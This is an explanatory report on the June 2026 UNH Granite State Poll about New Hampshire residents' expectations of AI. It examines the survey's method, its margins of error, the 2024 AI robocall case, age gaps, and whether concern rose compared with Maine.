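# The June 2026 Granite State Poll on artificial intelligence in New Hampshire

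## What is the Granite State Poll, and how was the AI survey done?

The Granite State Poll is the University of New Hampshire (UNH) Survey Center's regular survey of public opinion in New Hampshire, nicknamed the Granite State. On 4 June 2026 the Center published its latest results on artificial intelligence (AI). The UNH Survey Center (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of residents believe AI will have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years. But 59% of workers used AI on the job in May, up from 44% in October 2025, according to *Poll*, an article by Rains (2026) for the nonprofit New Hampshire Bulletin.

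The UNH Survey Center has conducted surveys since 1976 and, by its own count, now takes on 40 to 50 major projects a year. Its *Granite State Poll* page describes the poll as an omnibus, a survey that combines the Center's own questions with questions that outside groups pay to include. The clients share the fixed costs. In May 2026, for example, the Center measured consumer confidence for the Business and Industry Association, the statewide chamber of commerce, according to NHBR's *Gas prices cause NH economic indigestion* (2026). The UNH Survey Center (2026) published those results on 28 May as a Granite State Poll. It is unknown whether anyone paid for the AI questions. The AI report's abstract names no sponsor, but neither does the abstract of the consumer report, which had one.

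### From random selection to a completed survey

*Pappas Support Slides, CD1 Primaries Down to the Wire* (McKinley and Smith, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method, but it covers a later round of the poll, the August 2026 election survey. The Center attached a nearly identical statement to its Maine poll of 21 to 25 May, reported in *Platner Leads Collins in Maine Senate Race* (McKinley, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The New Hampshire AI survey very probably followed the same steps.

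The Center draws phone numbers and addresses at random and contacts people by phone, text message or mail. Those who agree join the Granite State Panel, a standing group of residents who answer surveys online. *Large Numbers of NH Workers Affected by COVID-19* (McKinley, Keirns and colleagues, 2020) described an early version of this process, in which the Center asked people who had just answered the Granite State Poll for an email address and also texted a random sample of cell phones. Only people the Center has invited can join, and they may not forward the invitation, according to the UNH Survey Center's *States of Opinion Project* page. By August 2026 the Center had recruited about 8,500 adults.

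The panel is "probability-based" because its members are recruited at random. Most online research relies on panels whose members sign themselves up, and those panels are usually far larger, as Baker and colleagues (2010) explained in a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. A larger panel does not make up for self-selection, because people who seek out surveys may differ from their neighbors in ways nobody can measure.

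Panelists then receive surveys by email, usually once a month or every other month. They can skip any survey or leave the panel, and each completed survey enters them in a quarterly drawing for a gift card, according to the UNH Survey Center's *Web Panel FAQ*. The Center also invites other residents by text. In August, 1,418 panelists completed the survey, a response rate of 33%, as did 725 people invited by text. The Maine poll in May had a similar mix, with 904 panelists and 493 people invited by text. About a third of each sample was therefore recruited by text, and neither poll's statement gives a response rate for those invitations. The split for the New Hampshire AI survey is unavailable.

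Everyone answers online and in English. Each link works only once, so one person can't submit several surveys. The Center keeps only responses that pass the survey software's quality checks.

The table compares the two AI waves. The October details come from Particle.news' *Pete Buttigieg Tops Early 2028 Democratic Field in New Hampshire Poll*, which covered the election questions in the October Granite State Poll. That month's AI questions were probably part of the same survey, though no source confirms it.

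| | October 2025 wave | May 2026 wave |
|---|---|---|
| AI results published | 10 November 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
| Field dates | Probably 16–21 October | Late May; exact dates unavailable |
| Respondents | Probably 1,547 | 1,198 |
| Published margin of error | Probably ±2.5 points | Unavailable; about ±2.8 by calculation |

The last step is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. If people under 35 made up a quarter of adults but only an eighth of respondents, each of them would count double. In August the Center weighted by sex, age, education and region, based on the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. It also matched the sample to party registration and New Hampshire's 2024 election results. The Maine poll in May used the same variables, and the 2020 study used all of them except past election results. No weighting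 statement is available for the October wave.

### The margin of sampling error

A survey of 1,198 people will not give exactly the answer that a survey of every adult in the state would give. The margin of sampling error describes how far off chance alone is likely to put it. For a simple random sample, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at 50% and n at 1,198, the square root comes to 0.0144, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028, or plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. If the Center could repeat the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the results would fall within 2.8 points of the true figure.

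Pollsters generally put 50% into the formula because it produces the largest margin. Embold Research (2026), another polling firm, calls the single margin a common, if imperfect, convention that works poorly for shares near zero or 100%. For a share of 64%, roughly the negative outlook in May, the margin is 2.7 points, so the convention makes little difference here.

Weighting has a larger effect. When some people count for two or three others, the estimate depends more heavily on fewer individuals, so chance affects it more. Suppose four people answer and their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 3. A standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish divides the square of the total weight (36) by the sum of the squared weights (12). This gives 3, so the four weighted responses are about as precise as three unweighted ones. Statisticians call the ratio of the actual number of respondents to this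 effective number, here 4 to 3, the design effect. Weighting multiplies the variance of an estimate by the design effect and the margin of error by its square root.

The Survey Center's published margins don't include the design effect. McKinley and Smith acknowledged this in August, and their ±2.1 points matches what the simple formula gives for 2,143 people. They listed the design effect separately as "1.9%". The percent sign is almost certainly a slip, since a design effect is a ratio and 1.9 is an ordinary value for a weighted poll. If the May AI survey had the same design effect, its true margin was about 3.9 points, and its 1,198 respondents provided about as much information as a simple random sample of 630. With the Maine poll's design effect of 2.1, the margin would be 4.1 points. A margin of about four points either way is therefore reasonable for any full-sample result.

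Other pollsters include the design effect in their reported margins of error, which makes those margins look larger than the Survey Center's. The AP-NORC Center (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,117 adults nationwide in May and reported a margin of ±3.8 points. Its sample was nearly as large as New Hampshire's, so most of the difference between its margin and the Survey Center's ±2.8 comes from including the design effect.

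Margins are wider for subgroups because they contain fewer people. In the same national poll, the AP-NORC Center (2026) reported ±5.8 points for 486 Democrats and ±8.7 for 219 independents and others. The subgroup sizes for the New Hampshire AI survey are unavailable, but the August sample allows a rough estimate. Each of its four age bands made up about a quarter of the total, which would be about 300 people in May. The simple margin for a group that size is 5.7 points, or 7.8 with a design effect of 1.9. The smallest of the state's six regions made up a tenth, which would be about 120 people in May, with a simple margin of roughly 9 points, or 12 with the design effect. Claims about what young people or residents of one region think therefore need large differences to support them.

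### What the margin leaves out

None of these figures accounts for people who never took part. The 33% response rate in August covers only people who had already joined the panel. Many others had ignored or refused the first invitation, and the Center does not say how many. For the national poll, AP-NORC recruited 24.9% of the households it approached, and 26.4% of the panelists it then invited finished the survey. Multiplied together, these give a cumulative response rate of 6.6%. The equivalent rate for the New Hampshire poll is unavailable, but it must be well below 33%.

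A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who answer differ from those who don't on the poll's subject. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses. It can give older men without a degree their correct share of the sample, but it can't correct for the possibility that those who joined an online panel are more at ease with technology than those who didn't. Baker and colleagues noted that some probability-based panels provide internet access to members who lack it, but the Survey Center's descriptions of its panel mention no such offer. People who are rarely or never online are therefore probably underrepresented, so the poll may somewhat overstate how many residents use AI. The effect on the negative outlook is harder to guess.

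The Center warns in its method statements that question wording and order can also affect answers. The question order for this omnibus survey is unavailable, but if the May questions on gas prices came before the AI questions, some people would have been already thinking about high prices when they reached a question on AI and utility costs.

Panel members who answer a survey every month or two may follow public affairs more closely as a result, or get more practiced at giving opinions. Some of them probably answered the AI questions in both October and May. That overlap would affect any test of whether concern has really grown, because the usual test assumes two separate samples.

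### The questions, and who is counted in each

The exact wording of the main question is unavailable. The Center's abstracts for both waves describe it similarly, as asking about the effect AI will have on the United States, or the country, over the next ten years. Rains quoted answers of "very" and "somewhat" negative or positive to related questions about areas of life such as medical care and elections. Rains described these as areas of life in New Hampshire, so the related questions may not share the main question's national scope.

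It is also unclear whether the main question had a middle option, such as "equally positive and negative", but respondents evidently had some way to avoid taking a side. On productivity at work, 39% of New Hampshire residents expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one, leaving 26% who gave neither answer. In the Center's Maine survey, about 60% answered the main question negatively and 22% positively (Palanza, 2026, *Majority of Mainers Pessimistic About Impact of AI*), leaving about 18%. The rest in both surveys may have chosen a neutral answer, said they were unsure or skipped the question. The Center often offers neutral and unsure options. Palanza reported both kinds of answer on data centers in Maine, and the August election survey had columns for both in its questions about candidates.

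A middle option draws people away from both sides, so the headline finding, that nearly two-thirds of respondents answered negatively, is more striking if the poll offered one.

The percentages also describe different groups of people:

| Subject of the question | Who is counted |
|---|---|
| Effect of AI on the country and on areas of life | All residents |
| Whether AI will mean fewer jobs | All residents |
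| Data centers | All residents |
| Whether they use AI in personal life | All residents |
| What they use it for in personal life | Personal users of AI |
| Use of AI at work | Working residents |
| Chance of losing their own job to AI | Working residents |
| Effect of AI on their own productivity | Workers, possibly only those who use AI at work |
| Quality of their experience with AI | Probably AI users |

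News coverage sometimes confuses these groups. Rains first gave the 59% figure correctly, as a share of workers, but later attached it to "New Hampshire residents". NHPR's *Poll* (2026), New Hampshire Public Radio's copy of the article, has the same wording. If two-thirds of adults had jobs, 59% of workers would be only about 39% of all adults. The margin of error would also be larger for workers. Two-thirds of the sample is about 800 people, which gives a margin of 3.5 points before the design effect and 4.8 after.

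The job-loss figure has the same problem. Rains gave "about 1 in 5" directly after a result for all residents, but in the Center's abstract the figure applies to working people. The abstract is vaguer than Rains about productivity. According to the abstract, a majority of working residents report no effect, but Rains limited this finding to people who use AI at work.

The question about experience with AI is the hardest to interpret. Rains compared "less than half of survey takers" in May with 55% of "users" in October. If those are different groups, the apparent decline could come partly from including people who do not use AI. The Center probably asked only users both times, but its abstract does not confirm this.

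## What do residents expect AI to do over the next ten years?

In late May 2026, about 64% of New Hampshire residents expected AI to have a somewhat or very negative effect on the United States over the next ten years. NHPR reported a three-point rise from October's 61%. The split between "somewhat" and "very" negative is unavailable, as are the shares of positive, neutral and unsure answers.

Those other answers total at most about 36%. Even if all of them were positive, pessimists would outnumber optimists by almost two to one, and the real imbalance is probably larger. If those answers divided as they did in the Center's Maine survey, about 20% of New Hampshire residents were optimists, fewer than one for every three pessimists.

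### Ten areas of life

The Center also asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on ten areas of life over the same period. NHPR published percentages for three of them and reported only which way opinion leaned on the other seven.

| Area | Positive | Negative | Overall leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 53% | Unavailable | Positive |
| Productivity at work | 39% | 35% | Narrowly positive |
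| Elections | Unavailable | 74% | Negative |
| News | Unavailable | Unavailable | Negative |
| Personal relationships | Unavailable | Unavailable | Negative |
| Environment | Unavailable | Unavailable | Negative |
| Cost of utilities | Unavailable | Unavailable | Negative |
| Education | Unavailable | Unavailable | Negative |
| Economy | Unavailable | Unavailable | Negative |
| Arts and entertainment | Unavailable | Unavailable | Negative |

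Sampling error weakens both positive results. With a margin of about four points, the true share expecting gains in medical care could be just under half. The four-point lead on productivity is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 4.9 points by the simple formula and 6.7 with a design effect of 1.9, so opinion on productivity is close to a tie. Maine residents were also hopeful about only these two areas. Palanza reported that 49% expected a positive effect on medical care and 46% on productivity.

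The UNH Survey Center described residents as "very pessimistic" about five of the eight negative areas, namely elections, utility costs, personal relationships, the environment and the news. It did not say this of education, the economy or the arts, so residents were probably less pessimistic about those three.

A negative leaning means that more people expected harm than benefit, not necessarily that a majority expected harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives full figures from a national survey by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who asked a probability-based panel about 13 areas and offered "equal" as a middle option. On household utility costs, 38% expected a negative effect and 14% a positive one, but almost half chose the middle option or were unsure. On personal privacy, 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Both results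 lean negative, but a majority expected harm only on privacy. In Maine, Palanza reported negative majorities in every area except medical care and productivity, and New Hampshire may well be similar.

### Elections and the 2024 robocall

Residents were most worried about AI's effect on elections. According to NHPR, 55% expected it to be very negative and another 19% somewhat negative. The combined 74% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points after allowing for the design effect. The other 26% expected a positive effect, expected no clear effect or had no opinion.

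AI had already been used to mislead voters in New Hampshire. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in an AI-generated voice that resembled President Joe Biden's. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported that the voice used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told people to save their vote for November. Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election.

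Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted to arranging the calls. He had paid a magician $150 for the recording and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. He also disguised the calls to look like they came from a prominent local Democrat, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. The campaign denied involvement.

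The criminal case failed. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer's lawyers did not deny that the calls took place. As Ramer described it, they argued that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll outside the voter suppression law. They also pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. (Biden won it through write-in votes.)

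Regulators and a civil court did penalize those involved. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued. Kramer never responded, and in October 2025 a report filed in the US District Court of New Hampshire (2025) recommended judgment for the plaintiffs on all four counts. On 21 November the court ordered Kramer to pay the three voters $22,500, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It also permanently barred Kramer from similar schemes, as the plaintiffs' lawyers note in Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*. Kramer has refused to pay the voters or the federal fine.

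The poll did not ask whether the robocall influenced anyone's answers. The call may have made the danger more concrete for some residents, but people in neighboring states have similar worries. In October 2025, the Center ran AI surveys in New Hampshire, Vermont and Maine. Elections, personal relationships and the news were the areas of greatest concern in all three states, though Kramer's calls had gone to New Hampshire voters. National coverage of the calls could have influenced people in Vermont and Maine, but the similarity suggests that most of the concern has broader causes.

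### Expecting medical gains and overall harm

Some residents must have been hopeful about medicine and pessimistic about AI as a whole. If 53% expected a positive effect on medical care and 64% a negative effect on the country, the two groups add up to 117% of residents, so at least 17% belong to both:

minimum overlap = 53% + 64% − 100% = 17%

The overlap could be anywhere from 17% to 53% of residents. If both percentages were four points too high, the minimum would fall to 9%. By the same arithmetic, at least 27% expected AI both to help medical care and to harm elections.

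These answers are consistent because people can consider some areas more important than others. Suppose someone scores medical care at +2, elections at −2 and everything else at zero. If the two areas matter equally, the total is zero. If elections matter twice as much, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, and the sensible overall answer is "negative". The published results are not enough to work out these weights. Counting positive and negative areas doesn't solve the problem, because one person may care more about medical care than about the other nine areas combined.

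A gain in one area can also mean a loss in another. Someone who expects AI to raise productivity may expect employers to need fewer workers as a result, and 72% of residents thought AI would mean fewer jobs. If the questions about the ten areas covered only New Hampshire, some people may have expected AI to affect the state differently from the country.

Another possible explanation is that people think AI benefits them but harms society. Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the* (October 2026) reported that 30% of New Jersey residents thought AI had a positive impact on their daily lives, 21% a negative one, and 42% both. For education, 20% thought the impact was positive and 39% negative, and for the environment, 12% positive and 48% negative. The polling center's director, Ashley Koning, concluded that residents "turn negative as soon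 as the question moves beyond them".

This would fit New Hampshire's hopes for medical care and productivity, since both could benefit a person directly, but not the strong pessimism about personal relationships, which are as personal as any area on the list. Not all polls find that people are positive about AI's effect on their own lives, either. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. However, Quinnipiac reported no "both" answer and asked about AI's future effects, while the New Jersey question was about its current impact.

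It is also unclear what respondents pictured when they read "AI". In a question on medical care, the term could mean software that reads scans, a tool for discovering drugs or a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. People may feel very differently about each, and may welcome AI in research without wanting a diagnosis from it. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 in November 2025, and only 25% trusted AI for medical advice, compared with 52% for school and work tasks. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on medical research and discoveries, 43% of people in the same age range expected it to be positive and 25% expected it to be negative.

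The main question is ambiguous in the same way. Some respondents may have thought of today's chatbots, and others of much more powerful systems that companies might build by 2036. They may also have differed in whether they worried about the technology itself or the people using it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

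A "negative" answer does not show how likely or how severe a respondent thinks the harm will be. One person may be sure that AI will do modest harm, such as raising electricity bills. Another may think AI will probably turn out well but answer "negative" because of a small chance of disaster.

### Who is most pessimistic?

Residents aged 18 to 34 were particularly pessimistic and those 65 and older were more positive, according to The Pulse of NH's *UNH Survey On AI*, a local radio report on the poll. Percentages by age are unavailable, so "more positive" may only mean less negative. The UNH Survey Center had described the same pattern in October.

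Figures from Maine suggest how large the age gap might be. *How Do Mainers Really Feel About AI?* (Palanza, 2025) reported that in October 2025, 85% of Mainers aged 18 to 34 expected a negative effect, compared with about three-quarters of those aged 35 to 64 and a slight majority, 52%, of those over 65. The group sizes are unavailable, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 33-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups. Even with only 100 people in each group and a design effect of 2, the margin of error for the difference would be about 17 points.

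The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a smaller gap nationwide when it asked about the effect of AI on the United States over the next ten years. In June and July 2026, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. About a third of each group chose the middle option, which may have narrowed the gap. The Center's results for individual areas show where young and old disagree most:

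| Expected effect over ten years | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over | Difference | When asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the environment | 67% | 35% | 32 points | June–July |
| Negative for household utility costs | 53% | 25% | 28 points | February–March |
| Negative for education | 51% | 29% | 22 points | June–July |
| Negative for the creative arts | 53% | 32% | 21 points | February–March |
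| Negative for the accuracy of online news | 63% | 43% | 20 points | June–July |
| Negative for jobs | 69% | 50% | 19 points | June–July |
| Negative for the economy | 45% | 29% | 16 points | February–March |
| Negative for personal privacy | 72% | 64% | 8 points | June–July |
| Positive for medical research | 43% | 63% | 20 points | February–March |

Each age group had only 200 to 300 people, so differences of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. Most of the differences in the table are much larger. Young adults were more pessimistic about nearly everything, and less hopeful about medical research. Part of the gap on utility costs exists because 35% of older people had no opinion on them, compared with 24% of young adults.

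### Why young people might be gloomier

Work is an obvious explanation, because young people have most of their careers ahead of them. In the Harvard Institute of Politics survey, 44% expected AI to take away opportunities for them and 14% expected it to create more. Fifty-nine percent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Forty-one percent thought AI would make work less meaningful, and 14% thought it would make work more meaningful.

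But the Harvard survey included no one over 29, so it can't show whether fears about work explain the difference between young and old. The national figures suggest that such fears explain only part of the difference. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about losing their own job or hours, at 44%, compared with 29% of people under 30, yet the under-30s had the more negative outlook. The age gap was also wider on the environment than on jobs. Still, Harvard's question about opportunities covers a fear that a question about losing a job would miss, because students can worry about careers they have not started.

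Young people may also be pessimistic about AI because they are pessimistic in general. Only 13% of Harvard's respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 30% expected to be better off financially than their parents. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), which covered Americans aged 18 to 34, found a similar mood. Asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, a larger share than either party received. Axios also described "suspicion, mistrust and fatalism" in this generation's views of AI.

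General gloom would help to explain why young adults were more negative about so many areas at once, but not why the gap was four times as wide on the environment as on privacy. Part of the reason may be that older people were already so worried about privacy that the young could not be much more so. Concern about climate change or data centers' electricity use could also contribute, but the Annenberg survey didn't collect people's reasons.

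A third possibility is that young people know less about AI because they use it less, but the UNH Survey Center's surveys seem to conflict on whether they do. In October 2025, the Center reported that young Vermonters used AI more often than other residents but were less satisfied with it and more pessimistic. In Maine the same month, Palanza called the youngest group the most "AI-resistant" because 51% of them never used it.

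The two reports may conflict less than they appear to. In Maine, 24% of those aged 35 to 49 never used AI, compared with roughly 40 to 50% in each of the other age groups. The difference between the youngest and oldest Mainers could easily be chance. The reports also measured different things, frequent use in one and never using AI in the other, and a generation with many heavy users and many people who refuse to use AI could rank high on both. Figures on use by age are unavailable for New Hampshire.

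National figures are closer to Vermont's. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those 65 and older. It also found that 37% of the younger group had used it many times or almost every day, compared with 21% of the older group, so lack of exposure can't explain the age gap nationwide. Bad experiences might explain it, which would fit the Vermont result, but people who already distrust AI may also judge it more harshly when they use it.

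Not every poll shows the young as the most pessimistic. Napolitan News (2025) reported that voters aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic age group in December 2025, when 57% of them considered AI good for America, compared with 41% of all voters. Napolitan surveyed voters rather than all adults and asked whether AI was good or bad for the country, so respondents may have been thinking more about its present benefits than its effects ten years from now. Neither difference clearly explains the reversal. The evidence that young people in New Hampshire are more pessimistic is still good, because the Center found the same pattern in two waves there and also in Maine and Vermont, but the pattern may not hold for young Americans everywhere.

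### Party and gender

No figures are available for New Hampshire breaking down the outlook by party or gender. The differences NHPR reported between Democrats and Republicans, and between women and men, were about data centers.

Elsewhere, party makes less difference to the overall outlook than age does. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, a gap that could be due to chance. So did 46% of independents, but the survey included only 157 of them. The parties differed more on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected a negative effect, and on jobs, where 66% and 50% did. For medical research, 57% of each party expected a positive effect.

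In Maine, Palanza found that political ideology made little difference to expectations about the job market. Roughly 70 to 80% of people in most ideological groups were pessimistic. The share was somewhat higher among socialists, at 84%, and much lower among libertarians, at 42%, though both groups were probably small.

There is less evidence on gender, and it comes only from young adults. The Harvard Institute of Politics found that 48% of young women and 40% of young men expected AI to take away opportunities for them. The gap between parties was wider, with 52% of young Democrats and 37% of young Republicans expecting this.

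## Has concern really grown since October 2025?

NHPR headlined its report on the poll "Concern about AI is growing among NH residents, but so is AI use". There is strong evidence that use has grown, but the evidence for growing concern is mainly a three-point rise in the share of respondents with a negative outlook, from 61% in October to about 64% in May. Two surveys of this size can easily differ by that much when nobody has changed their mind.

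### Testing the three-point rise

Both percentages have sampling error, so the difference between them has a larger margin than either one alone. According to Rayno (2025), in *Early Presidential Primary Polling*, 1,547 New Hampshire residents completed the October survey. By the simple formula, October's 61% has a margin of 2.4 points and May's 64% has a margin of 2.7. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

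margin of the difference = √(2.4² + 2.7²) = 3.6 points

The three-point rise is smaller than that. If opinion had not changed, chance would still produce a gap of at least three points in either direction about one time in nine. Researchers usually call a change statistically significant only if chance would produce one that large less than one time in 20. If the October poll asked fewer people the AI questions than the election questions, the change would have to be larger to be significant. With 1,200 people in each wave, the margin would be 3.9 points.

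Weighting widens the margin of error further. A design effect of 1.5, which would be low for the Survey Center, raises it to 4.5 points, or 4.7 with 1,200 people in each wave. With a design effect of 1.9, as in the August poll, the margin is 5.0 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points about one time in four.

Because the figures are rounded, a three-point difference between them could reflect a true gap of anywhere from about two points to about four. A gap of nearly four points would pass the simple test, but it would still be smaller than the margin of error once that margin accounts for weighting.

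Opinion may still have changed. With a five-point margin of error, the results are compatible with anything from a two-point fall in the negative outlook to an eight-point rise. If concern among all adults had grown by three points, a pair of surveys like these would show a statistically significant change only about one time in five. The Center would need about 3,800 people in each wave to reduce the margin to three points.

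### People who answered both times

The calculation so far treats the two waves as separate samples, but some members of the Granite State Panel probably answered both. That overlap can make a comparison more precise. If the samples contain different people, one may include more pessimists by chance, but someone who answers both waves affects the result only if their answer changes.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured how much interviewing the same people twice helps in its national survey, which 1,241 people answered in both early spring and summer 2026. In the full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%. Treating those samples as separate gave a 95% confidence interval from a 7.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. Among the people who answered twice, the interval was about a quarter narrower, from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point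 rise. Both intervals include zero, so neither method found a clear change.

The gain depends on how many people answered twice and how consistent their answers were. The number of repeat respondents is unavailable for New Hampshire, but if panel members made up about two-thirds of the May sample, as they did in the Center's other polls, at most about 800 people could have answered as panelists in both waves. Annenberg reported a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers to its question in the two waves, where 1 is perfect consistency. With 800 repeat respondents and the same correlation, New Hampshire's five-point margin would shrink to about 4.0 points.

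That estimate is generous because Annenberg's correlation covers the whole scale from "very positive" to "very negative". Its confidence intervals imply a correlation closer to 0.45 for whether someone answered negatively at all, which would make the margin about 4.3 points. The three-point rise would be significant only if nearly every panelist answered twice, their answers were highly consistent and weighting did not reduce precision. The Center could presumably compare repeat respondents' answers directly, but no such analysis is available.

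### Medical care and use at work

The same test gives different results for the poll's other changes. The table assumes separate samples, and the rows on work assume that two-thirds of each sample had jobs.

| Measure | October 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Simple margin | Margin with design effect of 1.9 | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative outlook | 61% | About 64% | +3 | 3.6 | 5.0 | No |
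| Expect a positive effect on medical care | 57% | 53% | −4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | Borderline at best |
| Workers who use AI at work | 44% | 59% | +15 | 4.6 | 6.3 | Yes |
| Workers who use AI at work several times a week or more | About 22% | About 25% | +3 | 3.9 | 5.4 | No |

Optimism about medical care fell by slightly more than the simple margin of error but by less than the margin that allows for weighting. The poll's percentages are rounded, so the unrounded fall could be anywhere from three to five points. A decline is somewhat more likely than not, but the poll can't establish one.

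The rise in AI use at work is far too large to be due to chance. Even if each wave had included only about 160 workers, with a design effect of 1.9, the margin of error for a 15-point change would have been 15 points. The increase in frequent use is much less certain.

NHPR reported that the share with a positive experience of AI fell from 55% to less than half, but this change can't be tested properly because the exact May figure is unavailable and the two percentages may cover different groups. If both covered only users, with roughly 850 in each wave, the margin of error for the change would be about 6.5 points after weighting. A fall to 49% could then be due to chance, but a fall to 45% probably would not be.

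The UNH Survey Center said only that "more than two-thirds" of October respondents expected AI to reduce employment. In May, 72% did. The share therefore rose by about five points at most, close to the 4.8-point margin of error.

### The case for a real shift

The best argument that concern did grow is that several measures moved towards pessimism. More people expected harm to the country, fewer expected gains in medicine, and apparently fewer had good experiences with AI. Each change alone could be due to chance, but it may seem unlikely that all of them were.

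The same people answered both questions, so the rise in the negative outlook and the fall in medical optimism are weaker evidence together than two independent changes would be. If the May sample happened to include too many people who dislike AI, that would raise the negative outlook and lower optimism about medicine at once. If the two changes were independent, chance would produce a combined shift this large about 6% of the time. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 12%. These figures are only illustrative because the true correlation is unavailable.

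The published changes are also a small selection. NHPR's article opens by saying that hopes are fading for the economy, health care and politics, but it gives an October figure for only one of the poll's ten areas of life, medical care. Opinion on the other nine may have worsened too, stayed the same or improved. Reporters tend to pick out figures that changed, so the published ones may make the shift look more consistent than it was.

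The UNH Survey Center's summaries weakly suggest that worry spread to more subjects. The Center singled out three areas in October, then named the same three in its June abstract along with jobs, utility costs and the environment. The longer list could reflect wider pessimism, but the Center may have asked about more areas in May or written a fuller abstract.

Differences between the surveys could also have moved the results slightly. The October poll asked residents whom they blamed for that month's federal government shutdown, according to Rayno, while the Center was asking about gas prices in late May. No information is available on how the Center weighted the October sample or how many of its respondents joined by text message. A change in either could shift the negative outlook by a point or two without anyone changing their mind, and the margin of error does not account for this.

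### Maine moved the other way

The Survey Center also asked Mainers about AI in the same two months. Palanza reported that the share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country rose from 16% in October to 22% in May. Rayno reported 1,094 respondents for the October survey, and McKinley and colleagues reported 1,397 for the May survey. With those sample sizes, the margin of error for the difference is 3.1 points by the simple formula and 4.5 points with the Maine poll's design effect of 2.1. The six-point rise is larger than both, so the evidence that optimism grew in Maine is stronger than the evidence that concern grew in New Hampshire.

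A rise in optimism doesn't have to mean a fall in pessimism, because people can move to the positive side from the middle. Maine's negative share was roughly 60% in May. The overall figure for October is unavailable, but Palanza gave the share for each of four age groups, which allows an estimate. The groups were similar in size in the May sample, so if that was also true in October, a plain average, listed here from youngest to oldest, is a reasonable guide:

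(85 + 75 + 75 + 52) / 4 = about 72%

Maine's negative share therefore seems to have fallen by about 12 points, well beyond the margin of error of 5.4 points. The estimate is rough, but even if the true figures were 68% in October and 62% in May, the fall would still be slightly larger than its margin.

| Expected effect of AI on the country | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, negative | 61% | About 64% |
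| New Hampshire, positive | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Maine, negative | About 72% (estimate) | About 60% |
| Maine, positive | 16% | 22% |

Other results from Maine fit this pattern. In its October abstract, the UNH Survey Center (2025) called medical care the "lone area" where residents were somewhat optimistic. By May, Mainers were also hopeful about productivity at work. In the title of its June report on the state, the center wrote that "Positive Feelings and Use of AI Have Increased".

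Without the missing figures for New Hampshire, we can't rule out that its positive share rose too, with people moving from neutral or unsure answers to both positive and negative ones. But the negative share does seem to have changed differently in the two states. New Hampshire's change was about 15 points higher than Maine's, and the margin of error for that comparison is about 7.4 points.

This is hard to explain by national news alone. People in both states heard about layoffs, warnings from AI companies and misuse of AI. If that news alone had driven opinion, Maine and New Hampshire should have moved in roughly the same direction. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March that Americans' views of AI were souring as they used it more, yet Mainers' views improved over a period that included March. National news may still have increased concern in both states, but then something else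 must have more than offset that increase in Maine.

It is hard to say what that might be. Local politics does not obviously explain why Mainers grew more hopeful, because lawmakers in both states fought over data centers during these months. New Hampshire's legislature failed to agree on a pause in construction, while Maine's passed one that Governor Janet Mills vetoed. Wider use of AI does not obviously explain it either, because use increased in both states. The share of Mainers who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 41% to 31%, according to Palanza.

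Another possibility is that Maine's October sample was unusually gloomy. The estimated 72% was well above New Hampshire's 61% that month, and above the "nearly two-thirds" the UNH Survey Center reported for Vermont. By May, Maine and New Hampshire were only about four points apart. If the October survey overstated pessimism in Maine, part of the later improvement was just a return to normal. A second Vermont survey would help settle this, but the Center's list of polls shows no AI report for Vermont in spring 2026.

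### How to word the finding

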